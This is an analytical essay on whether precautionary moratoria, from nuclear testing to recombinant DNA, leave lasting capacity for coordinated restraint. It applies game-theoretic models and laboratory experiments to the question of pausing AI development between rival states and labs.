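# Do precautionary moratoria build lasting capacity for coordinated restraint?

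## What a moratorium is and how to tell whether it left capacity behind

A moratorium suspends a defined activity, and its adopters intend the suspension to be temporary or conditional. Biologists have declared moratoria on their own experiments, nuclear powers on weapons tests, and treaty members on commercial whaling and Antarctic mining. A precautionary moratorium is one that people adopt when an activity might be dangerous but nobody yet knows how dangerous it is.

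For most of the years between 1974 and 1997, the US government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation and the riskier research on fetuses. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history by Cook-Deegan that a US bioethics commission ordered in 1997, describes what happened. Federally funded scientists, with one possible exception, kept to the rule, but the research continued in private clinics. The government could neither control nor track it there, because it had given up the influence that comes with funding. The policy worked if judged by compliance, but it left the United States no better placed to organise the next pause, and probably worse.

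Coordinated restraint means that several actors hold back together, though each could gain by going ahead. Restraint capacity is whatever lets them do so when they next need to, such as institutions, monitoring, agreed limits and habits. Interest in it has grown because of AI. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research if the need arose. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls building this capacity "building the brakes". One can favour building it without wanting to use it now.

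### Scope, actors and an ending

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could allow debtors to pay late. The word is now used loosely. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, by the legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016), makes it more precise by describing any moratorium by three features: its scope (which activities it suspends), who adopts it and whom it binds, and its termination conditions (what must happen for it to end).

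In 1991, for example, the members of the Antarctic Treaty bound themselves to suspend all mineral activity except scientific research. After fifty years they may hold a review conference and agree on a mining regime by majority. At the insistence of the United States, any state may also withdraw if a mining regime proposed as an amendment has not come into force within three years, and it may start to mine two years after withdrawing. Other moratoria end on a fixed date, after an outside event such as a measured rise in temperature, or by a vote. Enforcement depends partly on who imposes the moratorium on whom. A group that binds itself can usually do little more than persuade its members to comply, while a government or a funder can withhold money or prosecute.

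A ban, unlike a moratorium, has no built-in end. But drafters can give a moratorium termination conditions that nobody could meet, and SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to proposed restrictions on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, treats such a moratorium as a ban in practice. Cook-Deegan calls this "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Much of the American policy on fetal research fits that description. Congress wrote the restriction into laws that expire, so it looked temporary, but its sponsors meant it to be permanent.

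Regulation differs from a moratorium because it lets the activity continue under rules. Governments have reasons to be vague about this distinction too. In 1999 twelve member states of the European Union, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend authorisations of genetically modified crops until stricter rules were in place. Approvals resumed in 2004. The EU's official position is that there was never a moratorium and that it was prudently taking its time over a complicated assessment.

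These distinctions matter for capacity because people who run a moratorium practice both stopping and restarting on agreed terms, while those who run a ban practice only stopping.

### Three reasons to pause

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. A risk-management moratorium buys time to assess and control a poorly understood danger, as when molecular biologists paused certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974. A principled-conflict moratorium suspends something its opponents think is wrong whatever the risks. The restrictions on fetal research are an example, since no finding about safety would have satisfied people who objected to abortion. A bargaining moratorium keeps parties from worsening a dispute while they negotiate. In 2000, for example, the United States and Mexico agreed not to drill within 1.4 nautical miles of their new seabed boundary in the Gulf of Mexico, because Mexico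 feared American companies would drain shared reservoirs from their own side.

Real cases are often mixtures. Only a slim majority of the twelve that Herzog and Parson studied fall cleanly into one type. In whaling, some states worried about extinction while others thought killing whales was wrong in itself. The types are still useful because each involves different work during the pause. In a risk-management moratorium, people assess hazards and write safety rules, while in a bargaining moratorium they negotiate. In a principled-conflict moratorium they mostly keep fighting, and one side is likely to ignore any expert panel they appoint. Herzog and Parson hold that a good outcome depends much more on this work than on the suspension itself. If they are right, a pause during which nobody does any work should leave little capacity behind.

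A pause can also succeed without leaving capacity for restraint. The drilling moratorium achieved its purpose when the two countries signed a fuller treaty in 2012, lifted the suspension and began developing the area, but the capacity they gained was for drilling together. Motives also matter when insiders, the people who carry out the suspended activity, lead the pause. Some join because they fear the danger, and others because a voluntary pause may keep stricter outside rules away. A committee that insiders set up for the second reason may not restrain them later.

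### Three claims about a past moratorium

Someone who calls a past moratorium a success could mean that it averted harm, that it was justified by what people knew at the time, or that it left capacity for coordinated restraint. Each claim needs its own evidence. Whether the pause averted harm depends on how dangerous the activity was. Later discoveries cannot change whether it was justified, because that depends on the information people had and what would be lost by waiting. To judge whether it left capacity, we need to know what people built during the pause and whether it still exists.

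So a false alarm may leave something useful behind even if it averts little or no harm. A false alarm here is a warning that led to burdensome action against a danger later judged small or absent. The grid below shows roughly where four cases fall.

| | Left restraint capacity | Left little or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger real** | Nuclear testing: pauses from 1958 on helped states to reach treaties in 1963 and 1996 | Commercial whaling: overhunting was real, but members of the whaling commission still fight over the same principles |
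| **Danger slight or absent** | Recombinant DNA: the feared hazards did not prove substantial, yet the committee that reviewed the experiments went on to review gene therapy | Modified crops in the EU: official assessors kept finding the crops safe, and opponents did not trust them |

The right-hand column is more open to dispute. The whaling moratorium has held for decades and may well have saved species. But Herzog and Parson find that sound scientific assessments did nothing to bring the parties together, and may even have weakened the legitimacy of the institutions involved. In the European case, the new crop regulations of 2001 and 2003 did give governments procedures they had lacked, so some capacity remained. But officials who deny that they ever paused are poorly placed to learn from it.

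The lower left cell matters most for the general question. It is not paradoxical, because scientists who draft containment rules or sit on a new review committee do the same work whether the hazard later turns out to be grave or imaginary. The difference comes afterwards, when people decide whether to keep an institution even though no disaster has occurred.

### Five tests of capacity

"Capacity" is so vague that a sympathetic historian can find some after almost any moratorium. Five tests set a stricter standard: whether a body has authority, whether it is possible to see who complies, whether limits and end conditions have been agreed, whether the arrangement extends beyond the first group, and whether it has been successfully reused in a later crisis.

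A moratorium leaves authority behind if a body remains with a mandate, a budget and the power to refuse or halt work, and it fails to do so if that body dissolves or exists only on paper. The American restrictions on fetal research failed this test. Federal rules allowed funding for in vitro fertilisation research only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. In 1980 the government diverted the board's budget to a new commission, which could write reports but could not review projects. The review requirement stayed in force with no board to carry it out, which, in Cook-Deegan's account, turned a review procedure into a ban. About eight years later a health secretary decided to charter a new board but left office before signing the papers.

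Compliance is visible if others can detect a breach reasonably soon without waiting for a confession. Nuclear testing meets this criterion fairly well, since North Korea's tests drew protests around the world, although critics and the Russian government still disagree about whether Russia's very small experiments count as tests. The fertility clinics clearly fail this criterion.

On limits and end conditions, the participants pass if they could have said beforehand which acts would break the moratorium and what would allow work to resume, and fail if each side understood the terms differently. Such misunderstandings are common. The law and policy forum Just Security observes that people generally remember moratoria as stricter than their actual terms, citing a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity that merely invited governments to consider guidance on geoengineering.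 It also expects a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering to be hard to undo once adopted. That would harm the capacity for restraint as well as the researchers concerned, since anyone who suspects that a pause will never end has a good reason to refuse the next one.

A moratorium has reach if it comes to restrain actors who did not join at the start, especially reluctant ones. According to Just Security, the danger is that it constrains only those already inclined to behave responsibly. Both outcomes have occurred in nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958, but France did not join them, and its first test was one reason the pause collapsed in 1961. Three decades later, France declared its own moratorium a year after the Soviet Union did, and the French example helped persuade the US Congress to follow.

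Reuse is the hardest test. The actors pass if, in a later crisis, they hold back together with the help of the body, rules or habits that the earlier pause left them. They fail if they have to improvise from nothing or simply go ahead. France passed in part, since it resumed nuclear testing in 1995, met international protest and soon reinstated its moratorium. A body that examines a new danger and sensibly lets the work proceed has not failed, because it can have the capacity for restraint without using it every time.

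An observer can check authority, sight, limits and reach on the day a pause ends, but reuse may take decades to appear. If a moratorium does well on the other four and no later crisis has occurred, the capacity it left is *untested*. Untested capacity has some value, though less than the moratorium's admirers tend to assume. Reuse alone can also mislead, since people sometimes hold back twice for unrelated reasons.

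On this approach, capacity is lasting if it survives until the next serious test, when some actor has strong reasons to go ahead and the others need that actor to hold back. That test might be two years away or forty. Institutions can lapse before then, as the Ethics Advisory Board did, or survive while the activity moves out of their reach. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so, if hardware spreads, algorithms keep improving or someone releases catastrophically dangerous models.

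### The missing comparison

Any answer to whether moratoria build lasting capacity rests on few cases. Herzog and Parson surveyed the scholarly literature and found no earlier study that drew on more than two moratoria. They selected twelve that took effect, date from roughly the mid-twentieth century or later, stirred wide debate, and received enough scholarly attention. These criteria are reasonable, but they favour well-known moratoria and would exclude a pause that a few laboratories observed for a year and then forgot.

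It is also impossible to observe directly how much capacity would have existed without the moratorium. The freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica, for example, has at least two plausible explanations. While planning a joint scientific programme for 1957–58, the states involved made a "Gentlemen's Agreement" that their activities would not affect anyone's claims. The programme went well, and in 1959 they wrote a similar but sharper freeze into the Antarctic Treaty, which has held ever since. Perhaps, as in Herzog and Parson's account, the short, informal freeze taught the states that a lasting one was practical. Or perhaps they made the earlier agreement because they already preferred science to a territorial dispute, and would have signed the treaty without it.

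Selection makes matters worse, because people tend to adopt pauses where restraint is already easy. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who compares two districts' orchestras. One district has cut rehearsals by three quarters, yet its orchestra makes no more mistakes than the other, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. The board member overlooks the possibility that the orchestra switched to easier pieces. States also tend to choose treaties that are easy to comply with, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaty required little.

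Their remedy is to measure the *depth* of cooperation, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The depth of a moratorium is *x*₀ − *x*₁, where *x*₀ is the amount of the activity that would have gone on without it and *x*₁ is the amount it allows. A pause on experiments that nobody was about to run has a depth near zero, even if everyone observes it.

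Depth matters because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating as restraint deepens. Downs and colleagues model two states that begin with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. Each gains from the agreement but would gain more, for a while, by cheating. The threat that the other will retaliate by raising tariffs again for some number of periods deters cheating. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The figures are specific to the example, but the lesson applies more widely: good behaviour under a shallow pause is weak evidence of how the same actors would behave under a deep one. This makes restraint in nuclear testing somewhat weaker evidence too. The nuclear powers can now maintain confidence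 in their weapons without exploding them, so they may give up much less under a testing moratorium than they did in 1958.

Even without a proper comparison, some kinds of evidence deserve more weight. A pause is more informative if its participants gave up something they badly wanted than if they gave up nothing. A later committee is better evidence of a lasting effect if it took over the rules, staff or legal powers of an earlier one than if it merely came later.

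## Theory: how a pause could strengthen or weaken later restraint

In Downs and colleagues' tariff example, each state kept to the bargain because it feared the other's retaliation. Game theorists use small models like this to work out when actors will hold back together. The same models suggest what a pause would have to change to make the next pause easier.

### Temptation and fear

Suppose two laboratories, or two states, must each choose between holding back from a risky activity and racing ahead. The payoffs below are arbitrary, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row.

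| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a collective-action problem. Promises do not solve it, because a player who is certain the other will hold back still gains by racing.

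If the reward for racing alone falls from 5 to 2, each side does best when both hold back, and the only reason to race is fear that the other will. Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a deer but may each run off after a hare. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) describes two stable outcomes, in which everyone cooperates or nobody does. With the payoffs here, a player should hold back if the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by racing however likely the other is to hold back. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection to fear in a stag hunt, and to both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma.

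Either game can produce a pause that everyone observes, so an observer cannot tell from compliance alone which one the parties are in. Better evidence is what they do when they are confident that the others are holding back and could cheat unseen. If they cheat, the next pause will need monitoring and penalties. If they still hold back from work they badly wanted to do, they probably need little more than a way to reassure one another. The way a pause ends is also evidence. If it collapses after a rumour of cheating, the parties probably feared being the only ones to hold back, whereas a member who quietly leaves despite having every reason to trust the rest was probably tempted by what it could gain.

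Some actors may not want joint restraint. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two cautious players get 1 each and two reckless ones get 2 each, but recklessness builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two cautious players can expect 59 each, while two reckless ones can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint caution is therefore better once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. Players will see a dilemma only if they consider the whole race, because the next round alone gives them no reason to pause. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the AI race could create conditions for cooperation.

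Researchers disagree about which game the United States and China are playing over AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that both countries could get stuck in a race that neither can safely leave on its own. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the dangers make it a "trust dilemma", also called an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same view after raising the value they give to joint restraint from 3 to 5. They raise it because they think cooperation and deterrence would make joint restraint safer. These researchers disagree mostly about how bad the dangers are, rather than about the logic.

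*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) fits both views into one model. Two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost every domain. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of it. Each state's choice depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. The paper's formulas imply two thresholds if the states are equally capable, the winner gains everything, and there is fairly little uncertainty about what winning requires. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, the only stable outcome is a race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game, where each would pause if it expected the other to pause too. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other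 raced. The model assumes that the game happens only once and, optimistically, that both states share the same estimate of the harm.

If this is roughly right, research done during a pause can change the game the parties are playing. Evidence that a danger is grave makes it easier to agree on another pause over it, while evidence that the danger is slight rightly makes this harder. If the alarm proves false, any lasting capacity for restraint therefore has to come from something other than shared fear.

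### How long cheating can go unseen

One such form is the ability to notice cheating quickly. Suppose the two sides play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each holds back until it finds that the other has cheated, and from then on both race for good. *T* is the payoff from racing alone (the temptation), *R* the payoff from joint restraint and *P* the payoff from joint racing. *δ* is the weight a player puts on the next period compared with this one, and *k* is the number of periods a cheat races alone before the other side reacts.

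Holding back for ever is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). A cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* ever after, which adds up to [*T*(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + *δ*ᵏ*P*]/(1 − *δ*). Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If *δ* is 0.8, restraint holds with a lag of three periods but not four.

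| Periods before the other side reacts | 0.8ᵏ | Does restraint hold at *δ* = 0.8? | Smallest *δ* that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | Yes | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.51 | Yes | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.41 | No | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.07 | No | 0.94 |

Economists know this condition from the study of cartels. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission, derives the same thresholds for two firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In its model, a firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole market until the rival can change its own price. According to the study, even detailed information may not help sustain high prices if it arrives after a long delay. Scientists worried about safety differ from firms fixing prices, but the incentive to cheat is the same.

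Restraint is still possible in principle when information about others' behaviour arrives late. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, prove that if every signal arrives within some fixed number of periods, sufficiently patient players can achieve whatever they could have achieved without the lag. Players do this by treating the interaction as several separate games played in rotation, so that news from one round of a game always arrives before that game's next round. But this puts the rounds of each game further apart, so a long lag has the same effect as impatience. Kinateder (2010), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, finds that under certain conditions a fixed delay shrinks the set of outcomes that players of limited patience can sustain.

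The people who run a pause can seldom change the other terms in the condition much. Technology and markets largely set the temptation, and appeals from scientists will not make politicians facing an election more patient. But participants in a pause can agree on reporting, learn what a breach looks like and find out who would notice one. In the example, cutting the lag from four periods to three makes failing restraint stable, even with the other terms unchanged. So if a pause builds capacity, it probably does so largely by shortening detection, and leaving detection as slow as before wastes the best opportunity to build it. The lag also includes the time taken to respond, so early warning is of little use if the responsible body takes a year to meet.

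Quick detection makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who both expect a race will still race, because neither can do better by stopping alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that repetition can give a prisoner's dilemma the structure of a stag hunt. Monitoring makes joint restraint one of the stable outcomes, but the parties must still come to expect it of one another.

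### A pause between two AI powers

The repeated game suits activities that recur, such as experiments or weapons tests. It suits a race less well if one side could cheat in secret and win for good before the other could retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about innovative markets, where one firm may pull so far ahead that its rivals can no longer do it much harm.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a follower would take to catch a leading country by secretly breaking a pause. In its scenario, the leader is six months ahead, and both countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months while they continue safety research. Before the pause, about 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This source of progress disappears as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months rather than six to catch a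 leader that had stopped. But both countries keep installing computing power, which doubles every six months, so a secret programme would run faster the later it started. After a year of full compliance the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout.

Gan combines these times with a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race openly, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and the cheat's payoff falls to 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32 percent chance of finding it in time. But neither country will pay more for inspection than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.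 The less time a country has to respond, the faster inspectors must work and the more inspection costs.

| Month of the pause | Time to respond (months) | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from pausing, after paying for inspection | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
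| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, or at month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents it from ever beginning. If the countries also commit to equal safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Rivals who are more alike have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not sustain an agreement at the original cost of inspection.

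Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also counts being overtaken as a loss in itself, although in the worked example a leader that kept to the pause throughout would still reach the final level of capability first. When Gan uses the much higher risk of catastrophe in the scenario behind the model, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach, so its threat to restart is not credible.

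In this model, a country that cheated despite the deterrent, through misjudgement or a change of leader, would succeed about 68 percent of the time. To reduce that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on inspection, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

The direction of Gan's result is more robust than the dates. In every variant Gan tries in which the parties start with some time to respond, they have less after two years. This kind of pause gives inspectors practice but shortens the time in which their findings would be useful, so restraint gets easier only if inspection improves faster than computing power accumulates. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but companies that expected a long pause might buy fewer chips, and the parties would then lose response time more slowly.

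### What a pause could leave behind

A standing body can keep inspectors, records and legal powers together between crises, so the next group can respond to breaches quickly from the start. In Gan's example, each month saved in responding adds about four months to the agreement's life. The benefit depends on the body still monitoring the right activity, which is hard if the technology changes.

Shared standards help people tell a breach from an innocent act. Ivaldi and colleagues describe firms that cannot tell whether their sales have collapsed because a rival undercut them or because demand disappeared. They have to start a price war in either case, since otherwise any cheat could blame the market. If demand disappears more than half the time, even the threat of an endless price war will not stop them from undercutting each other. Laboratories that disagree about which experiments a moratorium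 covers also struggle to tell breaches from innocent acts, and an agreed list would spare them some mistaken accusations. The list would also give later negotiators a starting point. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that some understandings would be easy to enforce if the parties could work out what they were agreeing to.

A precedent changes what each side expects the other to do. In the assurance game above, a player will race if it thinks the other side is 40 percent likely to hold back, but not if it thinks the chance is 60 percent. Seeing the other side hold back once could easily raise its estimate by that much, though a shallow pause should raise it less.

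Personal trust can have the same effect more quickly, since people who know one another can call each other before they retaliate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes exercises in which participants play governments and AI companies. When they portray American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often leads to last-minute negotiations, which usually fail under time pressure. These exercises are indirect evidence about real governments, but they support the view that negotiators should know each other and have a draft agreement ready before they need it. Trust is probably the least durable of these gains, because it is lost when people change jobs.

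### What a pause could use up

People who made sacrifices for a pause may discount the next warning, even about a different danger, if the first danger turned out to be slight. Researchers have measured such false-alarm effects in other settings. Some discounting is reasonable, since a group that has been wrong before may well have poor judgement. Discounting damages the capacity for restraint when people distrust all warnings because one was wrong.

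Insiders may come out of a pause with more control. They understand the work best, so everyone else relies on them to report breaches, which lets them choose the lag *k*. A smooth pause can also strengthen their claim that outsiders need not get involved. This does little harm while their interests match the public's, but in a later crisis they may have the most to gain from going ahead.

A soft pause, meaning a voluntary one without legal force, can displace law. Legislators who see scientists or companies restraining themselves may decide that a statute is unnecessary, as some insiders hope. If a law would have cut the payoff of a detected cheat from 1 to −1, for example, it would have lowered the threshold for restraint, (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), from one half to one third. At *δ* = 0.8, restraint would then have survived a lag of four periods instead of three. If the voluntary pause later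 lapses, there is no law to replace it. But a voluntary pause can also give legislators time to write a good law, so its effect depends on how they use that time.

Work may also move elsewhere, as research on in vitro fertilisation did, leaving the restrained group with less reason to keep holding back. Ivaldi and colleagues show why with a model of two firms in which a newcomer arrives at random and competes away everyone's profits for that period. If the chance of entry is 50% each period, the smallest *δ* that sustains restraint between the two firms rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because a firm that cheats has less future profit to lose.

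Finally, pressure to resume can grow during a pause as researchers keep planning and companies keep buying equipment. If the temptation *T* rises from 5 to 7 while the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and players with a *δ* of 0.8 can tolerate a lag of only one period. The accumulated resources may also make the restart abrupt when the pause ends. The outcome then depends heavily on how people used the time. In Gan's scenario, an open race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leading country pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If it instead uses its computers only to serve customers during those months, the chance falls only to 71 percent, and the country also loses its lead. The percentages come from assumed inputs, but the contrast agrees with Herzog and Parson's view that the work done during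 a moratorium matters more than the suspension itself.

### The value of pausing over a risk that may not be real

The formula below puts these gains and losses together. It is an illustration and not an estimate of anything:

net value = *B* + *p*[(*q*₁ − *q*₀) − (1 − *r*)*d*]*L* − *c*

- *B* is the direct benefit, the harm that the present pause itself prevents.
- *p* is the chance that a real danger calling for restraint will arise later.
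- *q*₀ is the chance that actors would then restrain themselves successfully without having practised, and *q*₁ is the chance if they have practised.
- *r* is the chance that the present alarm is real.
- *d* is the credibility lost to a false alarm, measured as the resulting fall in the chance of successful restraint later.
- *L* is the loss that successful restraint would prevent in the later crisis.
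- *c* is the cost of the present pause, including the benefits of the work that people delay.

Suppose the pause prevents no harm directly, so *B* is 0. Let *p* be 0.1, the gain from practice (*q*₁ − *q*₀) 0.05, *L* 1,000 and *c* 2. If a false alarm does not reduce credibility, the practice is worth 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5, and the net value is 5 − 2 = 3. Now suppose *d* is 0.04 and there is a 10 percent chance that the alarm is real. The expected loss of credibility is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, which reduces the gain from 0.05 to 0.014. That gain is worth 0.1 × 0.014 × 1,000 = 1.4, so the net value is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6.

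A small change in *d* can therefore reverse the conclusion. With these figures, the pause breaks even when *d* is about 0.033. Above about 0.056, it would do harm even if it had no other drawbacks, because it would destroy more capacity than it built.

Precautionary pauses are hardest to defend when the risk is certainly not real, so that *B* and *r* are both 0. The pause is then worthwhile only if *d* is smaller than (*q*₁ − *q*₀) − *c*/(*pL*), which comes to 0.03 with the same figures. Somebody who thinks practice is valuable should therefore favour the pause if they expect people to forgive a false alarm soon, and oppose it if they expect people to hold a grudge. A large *L* does not settle the matter, because it multiplies the lost credibility as well as the gain from practice.

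The formula probably overstates the benefit of pauses because it counts lost credibility only when the alarm was false. If a pause averts a real disaster, the public sees no disaster and may conclude that the alarm was false. The formula also assumes that the gain from practice is positive. If insiders tighten their control or legislators drop a needed law, *q*₁ could be lower than *q*₀, and the pause would leave less capacity than before even if nobody resented the warning.

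The value of *d* also depends on what the public is told. Scientists who say they do not know whether a danger exists, and who name in advance the findings that would end the pause, have less to retract if the danger proves imaginary. A rehearsal, which is a limited pause or exercise held partly to practise restraint, may damage credibility even less if its organisers say plainly that it is a rehearsal. If they privately believed the risk was not real and told the public otherwise, *d* would have to include the chance that somebody finds out.

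## Experiments and field data on practice, uncertainty and false alarms

The values in that formula are not based on data, and the evidence relevant to them is indirect. Most of it comes from laboratory games played for small sums of money, and some from American records of tornado warnings. None of it concerns moratoria, but it shows something about how people behave when they do not know where a danger begins, when they have cooperated before, and when earlier warnings were false alarms.

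### Not knowing where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) separated uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be from uncertainty about how far people can go before they cause it. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

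When the students knew both the loss and the threshold, eight of the ten groups reached 150. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average group bought only 77 chips, too few for even the lowest possible threshold. Nine of the ten groups were certain to lose their money, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance of keeping it. When students knew both the loss and the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When they didn't know the threshold, they proposed higher targets, but 82 percent gave less than they had pledged.

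The incentives explain most of this, because a known threshold makes the game an assurance game and an unknown one turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose nine students have bought 15 chips each and the threshold is 150. The tenth can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6 on another 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. An expensive chip costs €1 and would bring the ten students €2 in total, but its buyer would get only €0.20 of that (€0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 return).

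If *X* is the loss, *c* the cost of an expensive chip and *b* its return to each player, full cooperation should be stable only while the range of possible thresholds is no wider than *X*/(*c* − *b*). In this game, *X* is 15 and *c* − *b* is 0.95, so the limit is about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with 500 students and five threshold ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

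| Threshold | Buyer's own gain from one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the pool | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None (one had a 7% chance) | 18% |

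The top and bottom rows exactly match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups and do not count as a replication. The sharp drop between the second and third rows is new.

Later experiments found a similar but weaker effect. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play in groups of six over ten rounds, so they could see one another's contributions. Ninety percent of groups raised $120 when they knew that was the threshold, compared with 30 percent when it could be anything up to $240, but average contributions fell only from $119 to $101. Halfway through, the experimenters unexpectedly gave some groups a narrower range. Learning that the threshold lay within 30 percent of $120 made little difference. Among groups that learned it lay within 10 percent,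 70 percent raised $120, though with ten groups per condition this improvement was not statistically significant.

Knowing the threshold may not be enough if staying on the safe side of it is expensive. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a larger online experiment with 750 people. Every group reached a known threshold that required half of its money, but only 64 percent reached one that required three quarters. Uncertainty about the threshold cut that 64 percent to 28 percent. It had much less effect at the lower threshold, where 80 percent of groups still raised half their money.

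A laboratory that makes a virus slightly more transmissible, or trains a slightly more capable AI model, is in much the same position as the students who faced the widest range. Its next step alone is unlikely to cause a disaster, even if everybody's steps together probably will. It may also not know the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know how likely each threshold was, although *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites another study that found no significant difference.

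This qualifies the idea that evidence of a grave danger makes the next pause easier. A larger loss does help in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, but when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the loss would have to rise from €15 to €95 before full cooperation became stable. Scientists may therefore do more for restraint during a pause by finding out where the danger begins than by showing that it is worse than people thought. If they cannot find out, the parties can still agree on a line, such as a list of experiments that nobody will do. They have to enforce it themselves, because fear of the disaster will not hold them to it. Barrett and Dannenberg's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members restrict trade with countries that stay out.

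Unlike the parties to most moratoria, the students all knew that a threshold existed and agreed on its range. The students could not punish one another, so the results are better evidence about voluntary pauses than about treaties with penalties.

### Whether cooperation carries over

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* capped the risk that a reckless player could build up at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. If people respond more to one another than to the hazard, a record of restraint might be useful.

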